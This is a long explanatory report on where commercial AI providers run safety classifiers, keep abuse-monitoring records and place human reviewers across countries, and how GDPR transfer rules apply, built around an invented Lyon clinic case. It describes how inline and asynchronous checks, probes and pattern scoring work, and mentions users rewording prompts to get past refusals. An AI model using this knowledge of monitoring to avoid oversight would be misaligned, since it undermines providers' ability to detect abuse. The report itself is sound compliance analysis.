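# Jurisdiction and data residency when AI safety checks run in other countries

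## What does a safety check do with a prompt, and in which places?

Companies that offer AI models over the internet examine what people type and what the models write back, looking for fraud, malicious software, sexual images of children, help with weapons and whatever else their terms or the law forbid. A safety check is any step of that examination, whether software or a person carries it out. The user, the computer that runs the check, the disk that holds a copy of the prompt and the employee who reads the copy can all be in different countries, each with its own rules on personal data, forbidden content and what a company must tell the police. One prompt can therefore fall under several sets of rules within a few seconds, usually without the user knowing.

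### A prompt from Lyon

In this invented case, a worker at a clinic in Lyon types a patient's details into an assistant that a French software firm sells to medical practices. The patient has swallowed a lot of tablets, and the worker asks what dose is toxic. The firm sends the text to an American company's language model. That company runs inference, meaning its computers apply the trained model to the prompt and produce an answer. When demand is low, this happens in a European data centre. When demand is high, the company's software sends the request to Virginia, Toronto or Sydney instead, depending on where chips are free, and the answer looks no different.

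The three destinations are based on Microsoft's practice. The company lets inference for European customers of its Copilot assistants run in the United States, Canada or Australia during peak demand, and turns this on by default for eligible organisations that signed up after 25 March 2026.

In the Lyon case, the clinic worker is the user, and the sensitive data are about a patient who takes no part in the conversation. The French firm is the deployer, meaning an organisation that offers or uses an AI system built on somebody else's model. The clinic also fits that definition, since it uses the assistant in its work. The American company is the model provider. Often there is also a cloud provider, which owns the computers and sells access to other companies' models.

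When the cloud provider and the model maker are separate companies, one may require a check that the other performs. According to *Data retention*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, some model makers require human review of prompts for access to their models. AWS staff do the review, and the model maker does not receive the text.

### Five steps

A check begins while the model is still working on the request. A classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories such as harmless or suspected fraud, scores the prompt and often the answer too. If the score passes a threshold, the service can refuse the prompt or cut the answer short. Microsoft runs such filters on prompts and answers in real time. The Lyon question could easily score high on self-harm, since someone planning an overdose might use nearly the same words.

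Some classifiers at this stage monitor text without blocking it. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes an open-source tool that can run checks inline or asynchronously. An inline check sits in the path of the answer, so the system can stop before it produces the next token (a word or piece of a word). The operator has to decide in advance whether to let the text through unchecked or cut it off if the check is too slow. An asynchronous check runs from a separate queue and adds no delay, but the user may already have the answer when the result arrives. The tool can also send asynchronous results to another server, which could be anywhere, and by default it removes the prompt text first.

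The second is the safety record, which is anything a company keeps because of a check: the prompt, the answer, the score, a reviewer's note. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer where the law requires it or where it considers this reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Anthropic keeps chats that its classifiers flag as violations for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A score can therefore outlast the chat it was based on by five years, which would matter to anyone who wanted to contest it. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after finishing a request, with some exceptions. For example, if OpenAI's classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps it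 for manual review whatever the customer has agreed.

The third step compares many requests. One question about toxic doses is ordinary in a clinic, but forty in an hour from one account, reworded after each refusal, would look different. Microsoft scores such patterns by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional, for instance because somebody keeps trying to get around the model's restrictions. Location complicates this step because a provider that served an account from three countries has to bring together the records, or at least the scores, or accept that it will miss some patterns.

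Human review is the fourth step, and it handles far less material. At Microsoft, a language model normally re-examines a sample of the flagged text first, and a person reviews it only if the automated review is inconclusive or unavailable. Reviewers can open only material that the system has flagged or tied to a suspicious pattern. They work from secured workstations and need a manager's approval. Customers with very confidential data can apply to have human review turned off, and a clinic's supplier would have good reason to, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails its customer, who usually gets a chance to explain but can eventually lose access. In the Lyon case that customer would be the French firm, so a clinic could lose its assistant because of something another clinic's staff typed.

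Very few prompts should reach the fifth step, a report to an authority. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Amazon's service for running other companies' models, AWS reserves the right to report apparent child sexual abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, or to another relevant authority. This applies to customers in any country. A question about tablets would not qualify for a report, but a photograph that a classifier misread might at least reach a reviewer.

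### Four facts about place

"Where is the data?" is really four questions, and a provider can answer one of them truthfully while the customer has another in mind.

| Fact | The Lyon prompt at a busy hour |
|---|---|
| Where computers process the prompt | Virginia, Toronto or Sydney |
| Where the provider stores the safety record | Europe, or the country that served the request, depending on the provider's rule |
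| From where staff can see the record | Wherever the provider has put its reviewers, possibly a further country |
| Where the company in control has its seat | The United States, at busy and quiet hours alike |

The place where a prompt is processed does not always determine where its safety record is stored. Under Microsoft's "Global" option, computers in any country that hosts the model may process a prompt, but Microsoft stores prompts for abuse monitoring in the geography the customer chose. For models that require a record, AWS keeps it in the region that processed the request. If the Lyon prompt were served from Virginia, its safety record would be in Europe under Microsoft's rule and in Virginia under AWS's. AWS applies its rule even to the routing option it recommends for customers with residency requirements, though that option keeps processing within the chosen geography, according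 to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*.

The third row is the easiest to overlook, because a reviewer abroad can open a file while it stays on a disk in France. Microsoft deals with this by using reviewers inside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) for models deployed there.

Data residency, data localisation, sovereignty and jurisdiction mean different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Data residency is a promise, usually in a contract, about where a provider stores or processes data. The promise may cover only storage. For example, OpenAI offers customers storage in Japan but not inference there. Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process data inside a country, so no contract can waive it. Sovereignty is about control, and a sovereign cloud is designed so that foreign companies or governments have little or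 no control over it. Jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules for somebody, judge them and enforce the result. Several states can have jurisdiction over the same safety record, because one may rely on where the disk is, another on where the company has its seat, and a third on where the patient lives.

Sales language can blur the difference between residency and sovereignty. In a 2025 announcement about sovereign cloud services, Microsoft said it would process Copilot conversations inside the customer's own country in 15 countries. In-country processing is a form of residency, so it changes the first row of the table, but the company in the fourth row is still American.

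### Why the request leaves Europe

Cross-region routing means sending a request to a data centre in another region or country, usually because that one has free capacity. Providers do it because the specialised chips that run large models are scarce. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that the company's large committed blocks of cloud capacity are mostly sold through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Microsoft had restricted new cloud subscriptions in some key American and European regions for lack of data-centre capacity, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 李's *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW* (September 2026). By April 2026, Anthropic had capped its customers' usage at peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

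The scarcity also varies over the day. Ten in the morning in Lyon, when clinics are busy, is four in the morning in Virginia and Toronto for most of the year. In *SkyLB*, Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured how load varied in logs of real chatbot conversations. It varied by a factor of between 2.88 and 32.64 in single regions, but by a factor of only 1.29 across five regions combined. They calculated from the logs that a provider that reserved enough chips for the combined peak would pay 40.5% less than one that covered each region's own peak. The routing system they then built cut total cost by 25%.

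Sending a prompt to another region adds little to the wait for a language model's answer. Xia and colleagues put the network delay between regions at up to 200 milliseconds, while a language model often needs several seconds or more to answer. The same delay is much more noticeable for a web page, which a server may prepare in a few tens of milliseconds, so ordinary web traffic mostly stays near the user.

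Sending a request to another continent can even be faster. Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, measured how long a small Claude model on Amazon's cloud took to begin its answer, sending more than 900,000 requests between regions around the world in August 2025 and again in January 2026. The typical wait was shortest when requests stayed close to home. But for requests from London, Virginia and Oregon, the time within which 95% of answers had begun was shortest when the request went to another continent. Martin and Dogar attribute this to queues for chips. They cannot see inside Amazon's system, though they did check that the network connections were steady. The Virginia result shows that overflow need not run from Europe to America.

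Price also gives customers a reason to let their data be processed abroad. AWS charges roughly 10% less if the customer accepts processing anywhere in the world, and OpenAI charges 10% more for data residency on its newer models.

### Why the check usually goes along

The classifier tends to run where the model runs, partly to save money. Having a second language model of similar ability examine every conversation could double the bill, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a cheaper method, called a probe, which Google now uses in its Gemini models. A probe is a very small classifier whose input is the main model's internal state, the long lists of numbers that the model computes anyway while it processes a prompt. Those numbers are in the memory of the machines in Virginia, so the probe runs there too. Running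 the check there also avoids delay. An inline check has to finish before the user sees the text, so sending every few words of an answer to Europe for approval would cancel much of the benefit of the routing.

This is an engineering habit, and companies could do it differently. Khatri notes that text-only classifiers can sit in front of any model, including one that the deployer reaches over the internet. The French firm could run such a classifier in Lyon before the prompt leaves, but the American company's own check would still run in Virginia on the same patient's details. The provider can choose more freely where the later steps of storage, comparison and human review happen, because they do not need the model's memory.

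### The legal questions

For the prompt from Lyon, the arrangement raises these questions:

- A classifier in Virginia scores the patient's details and stores nothing. Is that a transfer, the term in the GDPR (the EU's general data protection law) for making personal data available to a recipient outside the European Economic Area?
- Which company is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, and which is the processor, the party that handles them on its behalf? Does it matter that the American company is now enforcing its own terms as well as answering the clinic?
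- If there is a transfer, what makes it lawful?
- Can an American court or agency demand a safety record that the company keeps in France?
- What would change if the clinic were in a country whose law required health data to stay at home?
- Could the company detect misuse without moving or keeping the patient's details at all?
- Does French law, the law of the place where the computer stands, or the provider's own policy decide what the classifier must block?
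- If a reviewer in Sydney suspects a crime in Lyon, whom must the company tell, and whom may it tell?
- Should the standard follow the user, the deployer or the computer?

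## Where do the large providers run their checks and keep the records?

Suppose the French firm behind the Lyon assistant wants inference, the safety check and any record of the check to stay in Europe. No single promise covers all three. The large providers publish separate terms, often on different pages, for where inference runs and where they keep safety records, and the two locations can be on different continents. For example, a company on OpenAI's ChatGPT Business plan can choose to store its conversations in Europe, but OpenAI will still keep a second copy of each one in the United States for a time.

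The terms also change quickly. In January 2026 Microsoft left Claude, Anthropic's family of models, off by default for European users of its Copilot assistants, and it plans to turn Claude on for most of them on 9 December. Several of the pages are undated, so a customer has to guess their age from the models named in them.

### Where the model runs

Microsoft lets customers of Azure, its cloud business, limit where their prompts are processed. Its page on data handling for the models it hosts itself, including OpenAI's, was last revised on 3 October 2025 and describes three kinds of deployment. A standard deployment keeps inference in the geography the customer picked, though Microsoft may move requests between data centres there to balance the load. A Data Zone deployment in France allows inference in any EU member state, and one in the United States allows it anywhere in that country.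 A Global deployment allows inference in any country where Microsoft hosts the model. Under the Data Zone option, the Lyon prompt could go to Sweden but not to Norway, which is in the European Economic Area (EEA) but not in the EU.

Some features override the choice. Batch processing, a service for large jobs that can wait, always counts as Global. The text is stored in the home geography until chips are free, and those chips may be anywhere. So if the French firm ran its live assistant under a standard deployment and its monthly quality review as a batch job, inference on the same patients' details would run in Europe for the assistant and possibly in the United States for the review.

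Anthropic offers less choice to customers who buy from it directly. Its *Data residency*, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples and so probably dates from autumn 2026, gives two settings for inference. "Global", the default, allows any location. "Us" keeps inference in the United States. Neither setting keeps inference in Europe. According to an undated help article, *Where are your servers located?*, the company may send commercial customers' traffic to selected countries in Europe, Asia and Australia as well as to the United States, unless the customer has agreed otherwise.

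Each answer comes with a field that records where inference ran, so the firm can at least find out afterward. An administrator can also restrict a workspace (a customer's separate area for a project or team) to inference in the United States, and Anthropic then rejects requests to run it anywhere else.

To keep Claude in Europe, the firm would have to buy it through a cloud company. According to Anthropic, the web address or routing profile that the customer uses on Amazon's and Google's clouds determines the region. For Google's own Gemini models, choosing a region for inference would also determine where at least one check runs, because the probes that Kramár and colleagues describe read the model's internal state while it works.

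OpenAI's documentation treats storage and processing separately for its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to its models. The current version, which dates from after 24 September 2026, lists ten regions for storage. It offers processing in three of them, the United States, Europe (the EEA plus Switzerland) and the United Arab Emirates, where three models qualify. For the other seven, OpenAI may process the text outside the region and briefly store it there. Developers can also choose a region for each request by changing the web address, so one program can send a question to Europe and the next one wherever chips are available.

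ChatGPT users get different terms, set out in OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026. Customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans can have what OpenAI calls inference residency in the same three regions. This covers only work on GPUs, the specialised chips that run the model. Work on ordinary processors may still happen anywhere, and OpenAI gives extracting text from uploaded PDF and Word files as an example. If the clinic worker in Lyon uploaded a hospital letter, a computer outside Europe might extract its text before a European GPU processed it.

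On a plain reading, that wording would also extend the promise to a safety check that runs on a GPU, since the check is inference on the customer's text, but not to a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor. This distinction is odd because both would examine the same words.

### Copilot and the EU Data Boundary

Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is covered by a broader commitment, the EU Data Boundary. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026), the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, describes it as a promise to store and process data inside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, or EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). He says it goes beyond what regulation requires. Because the commitment is Microsoft's own, the company can make exceptions to it, and in 2026 there were at least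 two important ones.

Flex routing, the exception behind the Lyon example, lets Microsoft run Copilot's inference outside Europe at peak demand. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?*, an April 2026 article for administrators, Copilot first runs safety checks on the prompt and gathers relevant emails and files, then sends them to the model with the prompt. A question about tomorrow's appointments could therefore send a list of patients outside Europe.

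If that order is right, the checks on the question may finish in Europe before anything leaves. The checks on the answer must run later, either abroad or after the answer returns, and Microsoft does not mention them on its flex routing page.

Stored data stay inside the boundary, except that Microsoft may keep "limited pseudonymized data" outside it for security and operational purposes. Pseudonymised data have codes in place of names, which anyone with the key can reverse, so they remain personal data under the GDPR. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* (2026), from the Microsoft licensing advice site schneider.im, makes this point and objects that Microsoft does not define "limited pseudonymized data" precisely. Security purposes could plausibly include abuse monitoring, in which case a French clinic's usage patterns might be stored in the United States.

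An administrator can turn flex routing off. Microsoft takes up to a week to apply the change, according to its customer notice, reproduced in itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*. A separate setting covers Copilot in Microsoft's business software, such as Dynamics 365, and follows the main setting unless the customer has made it stricter.

For organisations that signed up after 25 March 2026, flex routing is on by default. For older customers the reports conflict:

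- The notice that itelio reproduces told existing customers that flex routing was on by default and would take effect on 17 April 2026. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* also reported it as on by default.
- A reader with a Dutch organisation, commenting on the Office 365 for IT Pros article, quoted a different Microsoft notice under which it was off.
- Itdaily's *Microsoft keeps Copilot data within the EU by default* reported that Microsoft had told the Dutch news site Tweakers it was changing the opt-out to an opt-in.
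- schneider.im drew a narrower conclusion from the same interview on 13 April: large companies, schools and public bodies might have it off, and others would have it on.

The account from schneider.im fits the evidence best. It explains why Microsoft sent two contradictory notices, and it is consistent with Microsoft's own page, which keeps the "on" default for new organisations and refers older ones to the notice they received. Itdaily's headline suggests that Microsoft dropped the default altogether, which is hard to reconcile with that page. So a small software firm in Lyon probably had flex routing on from April, while a public hospital in the same city probably had it off, though each would need to check its settings to be sure.

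Claude was the other exception. In January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's contract. According to its documentation from that time, Microsoft excluded Claude from the EU Data Boundary and turned it off by default in the EU, EFTA and the United Kingdom. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products, reported in June that Copilot sent requests for Claude out of Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres, mostly in the United States.

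The default was already weakening by then. In the spring Microsoft added a separate setting for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint. It was on by default for organisations in the EU, EFTA and the United Kingdom that had signed up after 25 March, although the processing took place outside the boundary. Some existing customers were told that the setting would also be on by default for them from 4 May, according to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. For some months, a European organisation could have Claude off in Copilot's chat window and on in Excel.

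The exclusion is now ending. On 5 November 2026 Lamanna announced that Copilot would process Claude requests inside the boundary by the end of the year, automatically for organisations that already used Claude. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that processing would begin to move in December, and that on 9 December Microsoft would turn on Claude for every EU and EFTA organisation whose administrator had not disabled it. The announcement does not cover the United Kingdom. Lamanna did not mention flex routing, so it is unclear whether Claude requests could still leave the boundary at busy hours.

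The change also leaves out the Claude models for which Anthropic must keep customers' data as a safety record. Topedia Blog lists Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as examples. They are off by default everywhere and have their own setting. If an administrator turns them on, Microsoft's contract and promises no longer cover those requests. Anthropic then acts as an independent processor under its own terms, according to *Copilot* by Cyberdine Systems, a Swiss hosting company that reviewed Microsoft's documentation in September 2026. These are the requests for which a European customer would most want to know where the safety record is kept.

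The company that runs a product's computers can also change even if the product's name stays the same. Copilot normally runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines, but in June 2026 Microsoft added OpenAI as a subprocessor. According to Berry (2026), some Copilot requests can now run on machines that OpenAI operates.

### Where the record stays

A request is processed in seconds, but a safety record is kept for weeks or years, which gives police, courts and hackers much longer to obtain it.

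On Azure, Microsoft runs a separate abuse-monitoring store in each geography that offers the model, so flagged text stays in the customer's home geography. The automated review keeps no text. Customers whom Microsoft has approved for modified monitoring have neither the store nor the human review. They can confirm this in their account settings, where the "ContentLogging" property is set to "false". If the property is missing, logging is on.

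According to AWS documentation dating from November 2026 or later, Bedrock stores prompts and answers where inference took place if the model's maker requires human review. This rule currently covers Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and AWS keeps the records for up to 30 days. If the French firm called Fable from Paris and AWS sent the overflow to Frankfurt, AWS would store the patient's details in Frankfurt. With worldwide routing, it could store them in Virginia or Tokyo, and a month of repeated overflow could leave records in several countries.

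The customer has to agree before any of this happens. If it has set retention to "none", AWS rejects requests to these models with an error. The setting applies to one region at a time, so the customer has to set it separately in each region it uses. It can also write a policy that stops its own engineers from allowing human review. For other models, what AWS keeps depends on the retention settings each model accepts. If a model accepts "none", as Claude Opus 4.8 does, AWS keeps nothing, whatever the customer has allowed. If a model accepts "default" but not "none", AWS keeps the text, but its staff do not review it.

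Microsoft's rule is simpler for customers because they have one place to name in a contract and one place to request deletion. However, flagged text has to cross a border again, from the country of inference back to the customer's home region. Under AWS's rule, the text crosses no further border, but customers have to keep track of where their requests went.

Anthropic stores its direct customers' data in the United States, regardless of where inference runs. Customers choose a storage location when they create a workspace and cannot change it later, but the only option is "us".

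Where the record is kept can therefore depend on through whom the firm buys the model. If the firm used Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, AWS would hold the record in the region that served the request, and Anthropic would not receive it. If it used the same model through Copilot, Anthropic would hold the record under its own terms. If it bought directly from Anthropic, the record would be in the United States.

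OpenAI's rules depend on the product. *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, which dates from about August 2026, says that OpenAI always keeps that plan's abuse-monitoring logs in the United States. If the customer chooses any other region, OpenAI also stores a copy of every prompt and answer in the United States for safety monitoring and enforcement, even if no classifier has flagged the conversation. It keeps the copy for "a limited time", but the article gives no number of days. A French company that chooses Europe therefore has its data stored in both Europe and the United States. The plan also has no inference residency, so OpenAI may generate the answers anywhere.

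ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu have separate residency rules. OpenAI says it stores data such as conversations, files and the assistant's memory of earlier chats in the chosen region. Data such as billing details and login data may leave the region, and OpenAI says its list of these exceptions may not be complete. The residency commitment does not cover logs without content. The residency article for these products does not mention abuse-monitoring logs, so an administrator would have to ask OpenAI where a flagged conversation goes.

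For the API, OpenAI largely avoids the problem by keeping fewer records. A customer that wants any region except the United States must first get OpenAI's approval for special monitoring terms and sign a contract amendment. In eight of the nine non-American regions, the customer must have either zero data retention or "modified abuse monitoring", both of which leave customers' text out of the abuse logs (with an exception for some images). In return, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies, so the French firm would get European storage but take on some of the enforcement itself.

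In Europe, OpenAI can impose two further forms of retention on particular customers for particular models after written notice. Under "private retention", it keeps the text in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. Under "safety retention", it may keep text that its classifiers flag, and people may read that text.

These logs may not stay in Europe, even for European customers. OpenAI promises regional storage of customers' content only "to the extent the endpoint requires data persistence to function". An endpoint is a service that a program can call, and a chat service can function without an abuse log, so the promise may not cover that log. OpenAI also excludes "system data", which includes metadata that contain none of the customer's text. A classifier's score seems to fit that description. If so, a score that marks a clinic's account as suspicious could be stored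 in the United States while the conversation behind it is stored in Europe or has been deleted.

### Who reads the records, and from where

Microsoft makes the clearest promise about reviewers, that those for models deployed in the EEA work in the EEA. The Azure page gives no location for reviewers who handle other regions, or for the language model that usually does the first review. The promise is also slightly unclear for Global deployments because it depends on where the model is "deployed". The French firm's account is in France, but the model may be running in Virginia. The account's location probably counts, since the flagged text is also stored there, but a careful customer would get that in writing.

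AWS promises that the Bedrock content its staff review stays within "the AWS boundary". Unlike Microsoft's "EU Data Boundary", which is geographic, this boundary is defined by the company, so a reviewer in Seattle or Bangalore would be inside it. AWS does not name the countries where its reviewers work.

Anthropic reserves the right to process data for safety review, product support and incident response in any country where it or its affiliates operate. The list of countries can grow whenever the company opens an office, though customers can sign up for notices about new locations. The "us" setting covers only inference, so an American customer that pays extra for it could still have its flagged prompts read abroad.

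OpenAI names no country for its reviewers in its residency terms for the API, ChatGPT Business or ChatGPT Enterprise.

### What a regional option costs

Several providers charge about 10% more to keep inference in one region. Anthropic charges 1.1 times its standard price for inference in the United States on Claude 4.6 and later models, and the same multiplier applies to Claude on Azure if the customer picks the American Data Zone. OpenAI's surcharge applies to eligible models released on or after 5 March 2026. AWS offers a discount of about the same size for worldwide routing. Google sets its own regional prices for Claude, according to Anthropic.

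Americans pay Anthropic's surcharge too, so it is more a price for staying out of the worldwide pool of chips than for European privacy. It also looks small beside the 40.5% saving that Xia and colleagues calculated for pooling chips across regions. The providers do not publish how they calculate the surcharge, and their costs include much besides chips.

Subscriptions to finished products, by contrast, can include data residency commitments at no extra charge. Microsoft includes the EU Data Boundary in its contracts with eligible Microsoft 365 customers, and OpenAI includes data residency with ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu.

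Choosing a location also limits which models and features customers can use. OpenAI offers data residency for two of its newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, only in the United States and Europe, so a Japanese customer who needs storage in Japan has to use something else. GPT-6 Astra's fast mode is not available with European residency. In the Emirates, ChatGPT with local inference cannot generate images. Anthropic's older models do not support the location setting.

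Bedrock is the only service where paying more for regional processing clearly keeps the safety record closer to the customer. AWS stores the text where it processed the request, so a customer who pays to keep inference in Europe also keeps the record there. Azure keeps the record in the customer's home geography under every type of deployment. Anthropic's surcharge has no effect on storage, and OpenAI requires non-American customers to accept limits on the record before it sells them data residency.

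For a European customer, the terms in early December 2026 compare as follows.

| Service and date of terms | Place of inference | Place of safety records | Who reviews, and from where | Price of a regional option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, models that Microsoft hosts (October 2025) | Chosen geography, any EU state, or worldwide, depending on the deployment | Chosen geography | Microsoft staff in the EEA | 10% more for Claude in the US Data Zone |
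| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2026) | EU and EFTA; the US, Canada or Australia at peak if flex routing is on | EU and EFTA, apart from limited pseudonymised data | No country in the flex routing terms | Included |
| Amazon Bedrock, models that require human review (November 2026) | Chosen region, or others if cross-region routing is on | Region that served the request | AWS staff; no country named | Worldwide routing costs roughly 10% less |
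| OpenAI API (autumn 2026) | Europe, if the customer selects it | Customers' text mostly left out of the logs; no clear regional promise for the rest | No country named | 10% more on newer models |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu (October 2026) | Europe for GPU work, if the customer has inference residency; other processing anywhere | No mention of abuse logs in the residency terms | No country named | Included |
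| ChatGPT Business (August 2026) | Anywhere | United States, with a temporary copy of every prompt and answer | No country named | No regional inference on offer |
| Anthropic, direct (autumn 2026) | Worldwide, or the US only | United States | Countries where Anthropic or its affiliates operate | 10% more for the US; no European setting |
| Claude on Google Cloud (autumn 2026) | Region of the web address that the customer uses | Outside the scope of Anthropic's terms | Outside the scope of Anthropic's terms | Google's own regional prices |

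## Is a safety check in another country a data transfer under European law?

Checking the prompt from Lyon almost certainly involves a data transfer. The French firm sends a patient's details to an American company, whose classifier reads them in Virginia, and European regulators would treat that as a transfer even if the classifier stored nothing. The question is harder when the patient types the prompt at home, when the provider is a European company, or when only a score crosses the border. Who decides what the check is for also matters, because that largely determines what the clinic owes its patients.

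### When the GDPR applies

Under Article 3, the GDPR covers processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" of a controller or processor in the EU, whether or not the processing itself takes place there. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the national regulators, quotes this rule in its guidance on the article. The clinic and the French firm are both established in France, so the GDPR covers what they do with the patient's details even though the computers are in Virginia.

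Article 3 also covers companies with no European establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The first ground fits the American provider poorly, because it sells to a software firm and not to patients. The monitoring ground may fit better, because a provider that compares forty requests from one clinic worker's account for signs of intent is arguably monitoring that worker. The EDPB applies Article 3 to each processing operation separately, so the provider could be subject to the GDPR for one part of its safety check and not for another.

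European law can also apply to prompts from American users. A provider might process an American user's prompt in Frankfurt when servers in Virginia are busy. If the company that runs the Frankfurt servers is established in the EU, it has a processor's duties under the GDPR for that prompt. Sending the answer and the safety score back to a customer in the United States is then a transfer, even if the user has never been to Europe.

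### The three criteria

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers but does not define them. The working definition comes from the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), which require all of the following:

- A controller or processor, the "exporter", is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
- The exporter sends the data to another controller or processor, the "importer", or makes them available to it in some other way.
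- The importer is in a country outside the EEA, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

One of the EDPB's examples closely resembles the Lyon case. A German company hires a French processor, which passes part of the work to a company outside the EEA. The EDPB treats the French processor as the exporter and the handover as a transfer, and it holds the German company responsible too. In the Lyon case, the clinic is in the German company's position and the software firm is in the French processor's, so the clinic would share responsibility for a transfer to a company it may never have heard of.

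The exporter and the importer have to be separate parties. If the patient typed the same question at home into a chatbot run directly by an American company, there would be no exporter, because a person who submits their own data is neither a controller nor a processor. In the EDPB's example, an Italian named Maria orders a dress from a foreign website. The website has to follow the GDPR if it targets Europeans, but Chapter V applies only once it passes her details to another company outside the EEA, such as a cloud provider. Chapter V would also apply if the chatbot company served Europeans through an Irish subsidiary that shared the text with its American parent.

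Chapter V would also not apply if a European AI company ran the check on its own computers in Virginia without a separate local company, which the EDPB calls internal processing. The company would still have to weigh the risk that a foreign government might demand the data, and the EDPB says the company might conclude that the processing would be unlawful. But whether the check counts as a transfer would depend on how the company had organised its subsidiaries, even though that makes no difference to the patient.

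The third criterion depends on where the importer is located. If the French firm contracts directly with the American company, choosing a European data centre may not avoid a transfer, particularly if staff in the United States can see the data. A contract with the provider's European subsidiary would be a better start. All three of Microsoft's peak-time destinations are outside the EEA. Whether the European Commission has approved a country's data protection affects how a company can make a transfer lawful, but not whether it counts as a transfer.

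### Text held in memory for a second

The EDPB's criteria set no minimum time and don't require storage, so a provider can't rule out a transfer just because its classifier scores the text in a fraction of a second and keeps nothing. The EDPB counts data that only appear on a screen, and its examples of making data available include granting access to an existing account and giving someone the password to a file. The law firm BCLP's *Updated EU data transfers guidance* interprets this as treating the granting of access like disclosure even before anyone has looked at the data, and asks whether that holds if nobody ever does. A classifier that processes all of the text is a much clearer case of a transfer than a password nobody has used.

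Encryption does not change this much. Microsoft notes that the data it sends abroad under flex routing stay encrypted in transit and at rest, but a model normally needs readable text, so the machine in Virginia has to decrypt the data first. Internet traffic passing through a foreign router is therefore a poor comparison, because a router can forward an encrypted message without reading it.

The objection might fare better in court, because EDPB guidelines do not bind judges and the EDPB itself admits that there is little case law. It cites a 2003 judgment, under the law that preceded the GDPR, in which the Court of Justice found no transfer when somebody published personal data on a website with a European host, even though people abroad could open the page. A provider might argue that brief processing abroad matters even less. But the French firm's software sends the patient's details to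 a particular company for processing, whereas a web page is open to anyone who finds it.

### Reading from abroad

Suppose a French firm's safety record stays on a disk in France and a reviewer in Sydney opens it. The EDPB treats this as a transfer if the reviewer works for a separate company outside the EEA, including another company in the same corporate group. It does not find a transfer when an employee of a Polish company opens the company's database on a business trip, because the employee is part of the company that already holds the data. By the same reasoning, access by a reviewer whom the French firm employed directly would not be a transfer, but access by a reviewer employed by an American provider's Australian subsidiary would be.

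The largest penalty for this kind of access went to TikTok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) examined how staff in China at ByteDance, TikTok's parent group, opened European users' data from July 2020 to May 2023. TikTok stored the data in Singapore and the United States. For the remote access, it relied on security measures and on standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the European Commission.

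TikTok's own assessment had found that parts of Chinese law, including the counter-espionage and national intelligence laws, fell short of European standards. The company argued that this did not matter for remote access, because the Chinese authorities could not lawfully compel anyone to hand over data stored outside China. The regulator answered that the staff's work had caused processing on computer systems in China. TikTok had not properly assessed how Chinese law and practice applied to that processing, so it could not show that its safeguards gave users protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

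The Commission fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for its privacy notice, which until December 2022 did not name China or explain that staff there could open the data. It gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers. The other European regulators involved raised no objection. In April 2025 TikTok admitted that some European data had been on servers in China, contrary to what it had told the inquiry. The Commission opened a second inquiry into this in July.

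TikTok lost most of its appeal on 3 June 2026, when Ireland's High Court upheld both findings of infringement in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2026). According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), TikTok had argued that a company need only satisfy itself that protection was adequate. The judge held that a regulator may check whether the company's assessment shows what the company says it shows, and that finding a gap in it is enough. The regulator does not have to conduct its own study of Chinese law.

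The judge also found that the regulator had made two mistakes. It had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had given no reasons for deciding that TikTok's newer measures, which included replacing names with codes, did not justify a different order. He therefore cancelled the orders and sent them back for reconsideration. The transfers had continued throughout the appeal because the courts had suspended the ban. The amount of the fine was also still undecided. In July, *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026) reported that the EU's highest court would give guidance before the Irish court decided the amount.

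The TikTok case is weaker authority on whether remote access is a transfer than the size of the fine suggests, because TikTok accepted that it was and argued about the safeguards. TikTok's staff also had access to the data of an entire social network, whereas a safety reviewer sees a small number of flagged conversations. The smaller volume might reduce a fine, but the EDPB's criteria contain no exception for it.

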